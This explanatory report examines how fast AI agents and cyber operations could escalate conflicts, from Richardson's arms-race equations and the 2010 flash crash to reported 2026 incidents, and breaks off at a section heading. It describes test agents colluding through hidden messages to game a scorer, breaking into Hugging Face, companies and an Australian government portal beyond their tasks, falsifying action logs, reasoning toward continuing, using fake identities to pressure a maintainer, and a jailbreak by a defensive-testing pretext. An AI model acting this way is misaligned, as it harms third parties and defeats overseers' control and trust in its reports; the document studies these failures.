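Here *x* and *y* are the two sides' levels of hostile activity, which Richardson often measured by military spending, and *dx/dt* is how fast *x* is changing. The term *ky* is the first side's reaction to the second, so a large *k* means it reacts strongly. The term *ax* is the restraint, such as expense or fatigue, that grows with the first side's own activity. The constant *g* is a standing grievance or ambition, which pushes *x* up even if the other side does nothing. For the second side, *l*, *b* and *h* correspond to *k*, *a* and *g*.

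Suppose the second side's activity, *y*, rises by one unit and stays there. The first side increases its own activity, *x*, by *k/a*, at which point its extra restraint balances the extra provocation. The second side then responds by *l/b* for each unit of that rise, so its response after one full round is *kl*/(*ab*). If this is less than one, each round is smaller than the last. The system therefore settles only if the product of the two sides' restraint coefficients, *ab*, is greater than the product of their reaction coefficients, *kl*.

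Suppose *k* and *l* are 1, *a* and *b* are 2, and *g* and *h* are 1. Then *ab* is 4, *kl* is 1, and both sides settle at a level of 1. If an incident pushes both up to 5, they fall to about 2.5 after one year and 1.2 after three. Now suppose *k* and *l* are 2 and *a* and *b* are 1, with the same grievances, so that *kl* is 4 and *ab* is 1. If both sides start at the same level of 1, then even without an incident they rise to about 4.4 after one year and 39 after three.

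The condition compares products, so a side that reacts weakly can keep the pair stable even when the other reacts strongly. If *k* is 4, *l* is 0.2, and *a* and *b* are both 1, the first side reacts twenty times as strongly as the second, but the system still settles because *kl* is 0.8, which is less than *ab*. In Jervis's spiral model, a firm act provokes another, so *k* is positive. In his deterrence model, an opponent who meets firmness backs down, so *k* is negative and firmness dampens the chain of reactions.

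Richardson's equations closely fitted the arms budgets of Europe's two alliances between 1909 and 1913, but he had only four yearly changes to test them on. The equations also treat the coefficients as fixed, whereas a government can decide to react less. Richardson knew this, and said the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think.

### What speed adds

Whether a disturbance grows depends on the strength of the reactions, but how far it gets before anyone intervenes also depends on their speed. Suppose each exchange takes a minute and multiplies the previous act by 1.2, and a human first looks after 30 minutes. By then the latest act is 1.2^30, or about 237, times as large as the first. If each exchange multiplies the previous act by 0.9 instead, the latest act is about 4% as large as the first.

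| Each exchange multiplies the act by | Size after 30 minutes, one exchange every ten minutes | Size after 30 minutes, one exchange a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| 1.05 | 1.16 | 4.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.73 | 237 |

At the slower pace, a supervisor who arrives after half an hour finds an incident somewhat smaller or larger than the original and can still correct it. At the faster pace, an incident with shrinking reactions is nearly over by then, and one with growing reactions is out of control. Speed is therefore dangerous when reactions grow, because it removes the time for correction, and useful when they shrink, because the disturbance ends sooner. It also makes misjudging the reactions more serious. Nobody can say in advance whether two rival agents will multiply each other's acts by 0.9 or 1.2, and at one exchange per minute the two outcomes differ by a factor of about 5,600 within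 half an hour.

Growth like this can't continue for long, because an agent runs out of money, targets or stolen passwords, and a market runs out of buyers. The calculation is mainly useful as a warning about how early a supervisor would have to check. After ten minutes, the act would already be about six times its original size.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) links Richardson's work on war to stock-market crashes, because feedback loops can amplify or dampen changes in both. Flash crashes are distinctive for their speed. Competition pushes traders to use programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, and the paper predicts more instability wherever there are more fast-moving agents. This is a prediction about AI agents, but there is good evidence on how simpler programs have behaved.

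### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

In 2011 a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book by Peter Lawrence. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* recounts how Eisen, the head of the laboratory, watched the prices until he worked out the rules behind them.

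Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller charged more because it did not own the book and would have to buy the first seller's copy if anyone ordered it. Each rule made commercial sense on its own. Together, they raised both prices by about 27% a day (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268), doubling them roughly every three days, even though the first program always set its price slightly below the second's.

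The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and the second program cut its price to $134.97 in response. Starting from about that price, the loop would have needed roughly 51 rounds to reach the peak, which would take more than seven weeks at one round a day but less than an hour at one round a minute.

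Neither program had malfunctioned, and neither seller wanted a price that no customer would pay. Each program responded only to the other's price. The used copies on the same page would have shown that the price was absurd, much as independent information helped during the nuclear false alarms. Eisen and the people he talked to also began to consider how an outsider might exploit such predictable rules. The episode did no harm because nobody had to buy the book.

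### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A similar loop did real damage in the American stock market on May 6, 2010. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the CFTC and SEC, the two federal market regulators, share prices were already falling because of the European debt crisis, and few buyers were left. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to a *New York Times* account preserved in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

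The fund used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began to sell them on. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The traders' computers then passed contracts rapidly back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-Mini trading in that time, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The E-Mini's price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The regulators concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb more sales, but the fund's program took only volume into account.

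At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and then began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the recovery did not depend on stopping the first seller. The pause apparently gave buyers enough time to return. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, likewise testified that the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders. It said that the last fall before the pause was 12.75 points in about half a second, and that prices rallied more than 40 points afterwards.

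A single pause for everyone had helped the futures market, but when firms paused separately, they took away the buyers that the remaining sellers needed. Many firms' trading systems stopped automatically when prices fell sharply, so that staff could check what was going on. Some staff wondered whether the data were wrong, and others feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market, which left some shares with almost no buyers or sellers. A few shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

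The cause of the crash is still disputed despite the regulators' account. CME Group defended the fund's orders as legitimate hedging, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. If the prosecutors were right, Sarao was deliberately feeding false signals into the loop. It is also unclear how well the pause would work in other crises. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought five seconds had worked well but might be too short after a major news event. The market-wide halts of March 2020, when the pandemic gave traders real bad news to react to, lasted 15 minutes each. The MWCB Working Group, which reviewed them, concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

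### From flash crash to "flash war"

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, applied the idea to armed conflict in *Foreign Policy* (2018). He pointed out that financial regulators had installed circuit breakers but battlefields have none, and that a "flash war" would be disastrous. Rodriguez, introducing a later interview with him, describes conflicts that spiral out of control with no way for humans to call a timeout. Scharre thinks militaries may feel forced to remove people from decisions if a rival's machines are faster, even if they don't want to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a more detailed version in which several nations automate their defences and an error sets off attacks and counter-attacks too quickly for people to step in.

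No such war has happened, and the analogy leaves out a good deal about states. A trading program responds to every small change in price, but governments ignore most hostile acts, so most disturbances die out at once. A foreign scan of a ministry's website, for example, normally leads to no retaliation. Governments also have political reasons for their choices and can accept a loss they could have avenged, as Pakistan did after the Indian missile. A chain of machine reactions could become a war without any human decision only if governments had first given machines the authority to use serious force.

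Other differences make war more dangerous than a market crash. Deaths cannot be reversed the way an exchange can cancel trades. One exchange could also halt every E-Mini trader at once, but no institution can do this to two hostile states. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes circuit breakers for military AI, modelled on those in the stock market. Each state could install them in its own systems, but a state that pauses alone may fear that the other will take advantage of the pause.

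Thresholds can also produce sudden jumps. Suppose a government ignores an intrusion until the damage reaches 50 times that of the first incident, and then considers retaliation. If each exchange between two agents multiplies the damage by 1.2, it passes that level after 22 exchanges, which takes less than half an hour at one exchange a minute. If the multiplier is 0.9, the damage shrinks and the leaders never hear of the incident. In the first case, they face something like Schelling's all-or-nothing choice, knowing little about how the incident grew. An automated exchange that leads to a human decision, perhaps with automated cyber defence on one side, seems more plausible than a war that machines fight from start to finish. It also fits the history of false alarms, in which errors reached leaders as information and people decided how to respond.

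### Pressure to deploy agents

A much slower loop affects how many of these fast loops exist. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, *Cyber Defense Review*, 2026) describes a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do and people's ability to control them. Agents are unreliable and hard to secure, so operators don't trust them and organisations delay using them. Officials then lack the practical experience they need to write good rules. Without adequate rules, new capabilities spread to adversaries as easily as to defenders. Once adversaries use agents, defenders come under pressure to deploy their own before anyone has fixed the original problems.

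This is closer to Richardson's arms race than to an exchange between two agents. Each cycle could take months or years, but it would put more fast systems into opposing networks with less testing and supervision. Two governments could enter the cycle for purely defensive reasons.

The evidence for the cycle is expert judgement. Researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute developed the analysis in weekly discussions over three months and did not measure how strongly each step affects the next. Their assumption that adversaries face "no comparable constraints" is open to question, since a rival government has its own reasons to fear an agent that might damage its networks or ignore its orders. Distrust may also slow the cycle, because an organisation that delays deployment has fewer agents to set off a reaction.

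The agents' own failures may also help a chain of reactions die out. The article cites experiments from 2025 in which agents often stopped after reaching a single objective, even when other routes were open. An agent that stops early is less likely to keep an exchange going. But developers are trying to make agents more persistent, and this effect would weaken if they succeed.

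## What have AI agents done in real networks so far?

Agents have carried out at least one large espionage campaign for human operators. In 2026 they also broke into several companies and a government website without anyone ordering them to. These break-ins happened during tests in which developers or evaluators had switched off some safeguards, and none is known to have damaged infrastructure or hurt anyone. But the agents were much more persistent than those in the 2025 experiments, which often stopped after reaching a single objective.

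### Espionage for human operators

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity on its service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and they broke into a few. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, they bypassed Claude's safety features by telling it that it worked for a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work, from scouting the targets to preparing the stolen data for removal.

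That figure is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work Claude did, and the small part done by humans may have included the most important decisions, such as whom to attack. Anthropic also found that Claude overstated its results. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its claims. Such errors are mostly a nuisance in spying, but a commander who believed a false report that an agent had disabled the enemy's air defences could make a much worse mistake.

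Anthropic announced the campaign on 13 November, about two months after noticing it. The attribution rests on the company's own evidence.

Other governments may use agents in this way. According to Just Security, an online journal of security law and policy, a US government memo on having private companies carry out cyber operations does not exclude operations by AI agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

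In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a "flag", secret text that proved it had succeeded. Each was told to use only one specified weakness and that it would fail if it used any other. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. An estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into through the permitted weakness.

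*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the models write out before they act.

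The agents shared a store of software packages, and some of them worked out how to leave messages in it. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer. One agent became a coordinator and sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It also appointed "recruiters", which persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but might help other agents.

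On 10 July one agent found working passwords for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents' messages suggest that they mainly wanted records of other test runs, which might show how the scorer worked. The next day an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join the attack. About 700 agents took part in total. Many described the attack in their reasoning as unethical and outside the task, but took part anyway to help the group.

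According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running commands on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private collections of code. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and working with other agents did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part.

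No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so for the purposes of escalation the attack was accidental. The agents arrived at that target through a series of subtasks that began with an impossible assignment. Their loops were also coupled, since one agent's discovery became the next agent's starting point. This resembles Richardson's equations, in which rivals' reactions to each other can keep growing, except that these agents were amplifying each other's efforts against a third party.

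The attack faded without any human stopping it. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of the central coordinators, and the stolen data had not helped any agent trick the scorer. The agents might have continued longer with larger budgets or more useful data.

OpenAI had already missed several chances to prevent this. Agents were leaving each other messages in May, and an internal team noticed that some had reached the internet by 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the test but decided not to stop the run. A week later the agents crashed the package store by overloading it. Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, so they shut it down and tightened the rules. They resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day agents found a new way to leave messages.

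Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had attacked the company, that the company did not know which model the system used, and that it had informed law enforcement. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish them from attackers and blocked the work, so the staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers.

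On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, worried that the attack had exposed its data. Three days later, during a separate investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords. OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled those passwords (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). If a government had asked on 17 July whether OpenAI was behind the attack, OpenAI's staff could have denied it in good faith.

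The published government response that month was mild. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, used the case to advise caution in deploying AI agents. Two months later, the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website.

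### When agents kept going after leaving the test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. In each, Claude was given a hacking exercise against a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, and the instructions set no limits on where it could search.

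In the first case, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking passwords and, from one database, several hundred rows of data. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used passwords stolen from that system to go further into the company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real and was not part of the exercise.

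Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to operational failures than to problems with the models, because it had told the models they were in a simulation. It later withdrew much of that explanation. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history of the run, were much more likely to recognise the systems as real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

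The research model may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking in most of the replays. Opus 4.7 responded better to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and attacked significantly less often when the researchers added them. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

These experiments suggest that ordering an agent to stay within limits may not be enough to keep it there. A military might tell its agent to leave civilian hospitals alone, but the agent must first recognise that a computer belongs to a hospital, and the evidence may be incomplete. If its reasoning favours continuing the operation, it could classify the hospital as a permitted target and report that it had followed its orders.

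The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, had a similar problem in the same month. It had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

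In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but he refused. An agent also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Some tasks contained mistakes that made them look unsolvable within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

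AISI found no real-world harm, but says that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases. Its staff noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. Anyone who traced the attack to its source would have found British government computers.

### An Australian government website

In June 2026, during an internal research test, OpenAI asked an AI agent to find information about public spending on medicine. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, broke into an Australian government website, although it had no instructions to hack anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages released in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and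 Welfare. It then got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records.

This happened on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of earlier agent activity, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. It sent the message to an inbox where members of the public report security problems, and nobody opened the message for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand the facts better, but had since learned that it was better to give a warning based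 on partial information.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, and called it "obviously unacceptable". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that his government had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". Ministers said they would examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

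The government knew more than most victims do when it chose this response, because by the time ministers heard about the breach, a company from an allied country had admitted responsibility and explained what the agent was supposed to be doing. Even so, the ministers' early account was incomplete. Marles said that contacts with three other government sites appeared normal, but OpenAI confirmed at the inquiry that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, and that some of the data was not public (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

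OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents caused by agents acting against its intentions. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a similar incident in May 2026, when Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results.

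### How long discovery took

| Incident | When agents acted (2026) | Who noticed | When victims learned whose agents they were | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier Claude model attacks third parties | January | Anthropic, after a further search in August | By September | September |
| Claude enters three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
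| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | 16 July, with OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| UK AISI tests | 25–28 July | A software maintainer, and AISI on 28 July | By early August | 4 August |

The false nuclear alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted about half an hour, and officers could check it against other sensors. In most of these intrusions, however, the responsible organisation did not know for weeks or months that anything had happened. A hotline between two governments would not have helped then, because neither would have had anything to report.

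The victims often did not notice either. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had detected the intrusion, and Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Anthropic missed its January case in its first search because it had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. OpenAI has said its review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. An intelligence service running agents in secret might not have the money or staff for a search on this scale, and it would have little reason to publish what it found.

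The number of known incidents is therefore a minimum, and it mainly reflects which developers looked for them. The count alone does not show how often agents exceed their orders, because Anthropic's few cases came from a very large number of runs. Dividing incidents by runs would also be misleading, because most of those runs gave the agent no opportunity to attack a real system.

### Can anyone trust the agents' own records?

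An owner who suspects that an agent went too far will usually check the agent's record of its actions first, but agents have sometimes altered these records. In the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues found altered records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. The agents had found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. All the alterations they found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning showed that the aim was to fool the automatic scorer. Subtler changes could have escaped notice. In the UK tests, the agent that tried to plant malicious code edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public. Anthropic found no such concealment in its own cases.

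Even an accurate record can mislead reviewers. Anthropic later tested an automated monitor on Mythos 5's reasoning. The monitor missed the incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the systems were simulated. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes in the analysis and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. The researchers could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

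They had six days and used about $400,000 worth of computing for their analysis. A government accused of an attack might have only hours to work out what its agents had done. Logs that the agents could not access would help, much as independent radar helped in 1979.

### How close are agents to running a campaign alone?

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon et al., 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets a higher threshold. A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent could operate against well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. Just Security puts such an agent's capability at the level of a sophisticated criminal group, and possibly of an intelligence agency.

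The July agents met part of this definition. They worked without supervision and found several previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them. But the attack on Hugging Face lasted days, and Anthropic's runs took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Claude also got into its victims' systems by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, so those cases provide little evidence of how agents would perform against a well-defended network.

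The agents also depended on their developers for computing power. An agent operating alone for months would need to pay for its own computers, and IAPS's *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* separately analyzes how it might do so. Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address, but failed. It eventually found an email provider that did not require a number. The July agents overcame one limit on their lifespan because later agents could continue the work of earlier ones. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material left over from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access to the package store.

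Agents are improving quickly. When Anthropic announced the espionage campaign in November 2025, it cited evaluations in which cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. The IAPS report mentions two unlikely but severe dangers from agents that reach its threshold: a cyber operation that inadvertently sets off nuclear escalation, and a sustained loss of control over rogue agents. Nothing in the 2026 incidents came close to nuclear escalation. There is a mild precedent for loss of control, because OpenAI lost control of its agents for several days, though it could still end their runs by switching off its own machines.

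People disagree about how far these incidents apply outside testing. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and Anthropic says its cyber filters would have blocked its three main incidents. Both companies are judging their own products, but the claims are plausible because the agents were openly doing things that such filters are designed to catch. The impossible tasks also gave the agents an unusual incentive to cheat.

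A military cyber command, however, can't use a filter that blocks hacking, so its agents would run in something like the test configuration. They would also face hard or impossible objectives whenever the enemy's defences were good. A careful command would set clearer limits and monitor its agents more closely than OpenAI did in July, although OpenAI's staff had also believed their agents were securely contained.

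## How could an infrastructure operation be read as the start of a war?

The agents that left their tests in 2026 did so in peacetime, and by the time Australian ministers had to respond to one of them, its owner had explained what it was supposed to be doing. A government that finds an intruder in its power grid or missile-warning network during a military crisis may have no such explanation. It could wrongly conclude that a war was starting if it mistook spying for preparation for an attack, if an operation against conventional forces also reached nuclear ones, if malicious code spread further than its owner intended, or if an automated defence did something that looked like an attack.

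### Spying that looks like sabotage

A powerful cyberattack usually needs long preparation inside the target's network. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) contrasts this with missiles, which a country can develop and test at home. The hackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 first spent a long time learning how the grid worked. Spying requires the same kind of access, so a state that breaks into a rival's networks for defensive reasons, such as learning what the rival is planning, still gives the rival reason to feel threatened. Buchanan called this the cybersecurity dilemma, in a book of that name.

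In a crisis, B could mistake a break-in that A carried out months or years earlier for the start of a war. For example, after two aircraft collide and a crisis begins, B's staff might search their military network harder, find the hidden code, and look for signs of its purpose. A sudden increase in traffic between the code and its owner might suggest an attack, but ordinary spying can produce the same traffic, and an attack can come without it. A can't easily reassure B. Admitting to the break-in would help B end it, and B would have little reason to trust a promise only to spy, because A could use the same access to wipe files the next day. If B's leaders assume that A is preparing to attack, they have a reason to act before A does.

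Buchanan and Cunningham give several reasons why leaders might assume the worst. Leaders may fear losing weapons they are counting on, the crisis has already made the other side look hostile, and surprise can turn into anger. Senior officials may be alarmed by something their own specialists consider routine, and those specialists may not be in the room. In 1998 and 1999, Russian hackers broke into unclassified American networks, and the deputy defence secretary told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". But leaders might instead decide that the threat was bluster, or that they had better reasons to avoid a fight. When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote, the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both acquired these cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s, so they concluded only that the risk "cannot be dismissed".

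The best-known real case of such access involves Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies attribute to the Chinese state. China denies responsibility. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published in February 2024 by the US cyber-defence agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI, reports that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations. Some were on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. In some networks the group had kept its access for at least five years. It mostly used stolen passwords and the networks' own administrative tools, which left little malicious code to find. In one case it reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

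The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning, or gaining hidden access in peacetime so it could disrupt these systems later. Its choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage. After taking passwords it mostly stayed quiet, and it returned to the same organisations over several years to maintain its access. TSA's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024) describes a wider shift in Chinese activity from espionage to pre-positioning.

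Investigators can therefore sometimes tell the two apart, at least when they have evidence from many victims over several years. But the group's activity was still a form of spying. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the agencies' view that it "primarily collects information that would facilitate follow-on actions with physical impacts". A confident judgement about its purpose could make a crisis worse. According to a US intelligence assessment quoted by CISA, a Chinese strike on infrastructure would be meant to slow US decisions, cause panic and interfere with troop deployments. In December 2023 Washington disrupted the hijacked routers the group was using, and published its findings two months later. If Washington found the same group in a port's network while ships were loading for Taiwan, it would have grounds to think that an attack was close.

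Volt Typhoon's operators did much of their work by hand, which limited its scale. Agents would remove this limit, since one operator could run hundreds or thousands of them (Csernatoni and Pawlak, *When AI Agents Attack*, 2026). Suppose B has a 2% chance of finding any given intrusion during a tense week. With ten intrusions, the chance that it finds at least one is 18%, and with 200 it is 98%. These figures assume that the discoveries are independent, but agents built on the same model may use similar methods. B might therefore find nothing for months and then, once it knew what to look for, find dozens of intrusions in a day. This would look to B's leaders like coordinated preparation for war, even if A had planned nothing of the kind.

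Faster preparation could either lower or raise the risk of misreading. Buchanan and Cunningham assume that a state has to prepare its attack long before a crisis, because starting during one is almost certainly too late. If agents cut the preparation from months to days, A could stay out of B's grid in peacetime without giving up the option to attack it, which would remove a standing cause of suspicion. But B would then have to treat every break-in that began during the crisis as possible preparation for an attack.

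The ambiguity comes from the access itself, not from the use of agents. Agents have also had trouble with good defences. In a British government test described by Csernatoni and Pawlak, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step intrusion but struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. Newer models may do better, and many infrastructure networks are easier targets. Some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small organisations with limited security that provided critical services to larger ones.

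### Conventional targets with a nuclear role

Such a mistake is more dangerous when nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, networks or bases, which is known as entanglement. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) examines a modern version of the danger that Posen saw in NATO's plans to hunt Soviet submarines. The satellites and radars that would warn the United States of a nuclear attack can also help it in a conventional war, for example by detecting shorter-range missiles, so China or Russia would have strong reasons to attack them. Even if the attacker only wanted its conventional missiles to get through, the United States would lose part of its ability to detect a nuclear attack.

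The loss could lead to nuclear escalation in several ways. A government that fears for its nuclear forces may feel pressure to use them first. Even a government confident in its second-strike capability may take the damage to its sensors as a sign that a nuclear attack is coming, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Or its leaders may worry that they are about to lose the chance to destroy some of the enemy's weapons before launch. Acton later added that the United States could not disarm Russia or China this way, but that its leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not understand how badly it would work.

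American nuclear warning and communication systems have little redundancy. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, once older systems retire the United States will rely on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, with a handful of ground stations and aircraft as backup. Acton (2019), in *For Better or For Worse*, attributes the loss of redundancy to cost-cutting after the Cold War.

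Hacking adds problems that missiles do not. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) points out that a government seldom knows whether a spy satellite has seen through its camouflage, but if it discovers cyber espionage in its nuclear command network, it knows for certain that some of its defences have failed. It may also mistake a malfunction for an attack. If an ageing component breaks down during a crisis, the operators may be tempted to report a cyberattack, especially if they would otherwise take the blame.

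Experts disagree about how exposed these systems are. Acton cites three Russian specialists, one of them a former general in the missile forces, who thought Russia's nuclear command systems were so isolated that hackers probably could not reach them. Another Russian scholar called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new threats. Some operations against nuclear-related systems have not led to escalation. The United States used hacking to interfere with the command and guidance of North Korean missiles around test launches, and the Cato Institute, an American think tank, counts this as a case of avoided escalation. But North Korea was testing missiles at the time and did not expect to need them immediately.

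An agent adds to this danger mainly by entering systems nobody sent it into. A's officers could order it to keep out of nuclear systems, but they may not know which systems those are, because governments say little about which conventional networks also serve nuclear forces. The agent would have to identify them from file names and server labels, and in 2026 some agents failed to recognise much plainer signs that they had left a simulation. Governments created this entanglement through decisions about satellites and networks long before agents existed, and it will change slowly. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) notes that even modest modifications to American warheads typically take ten years.

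### Damage that spreads

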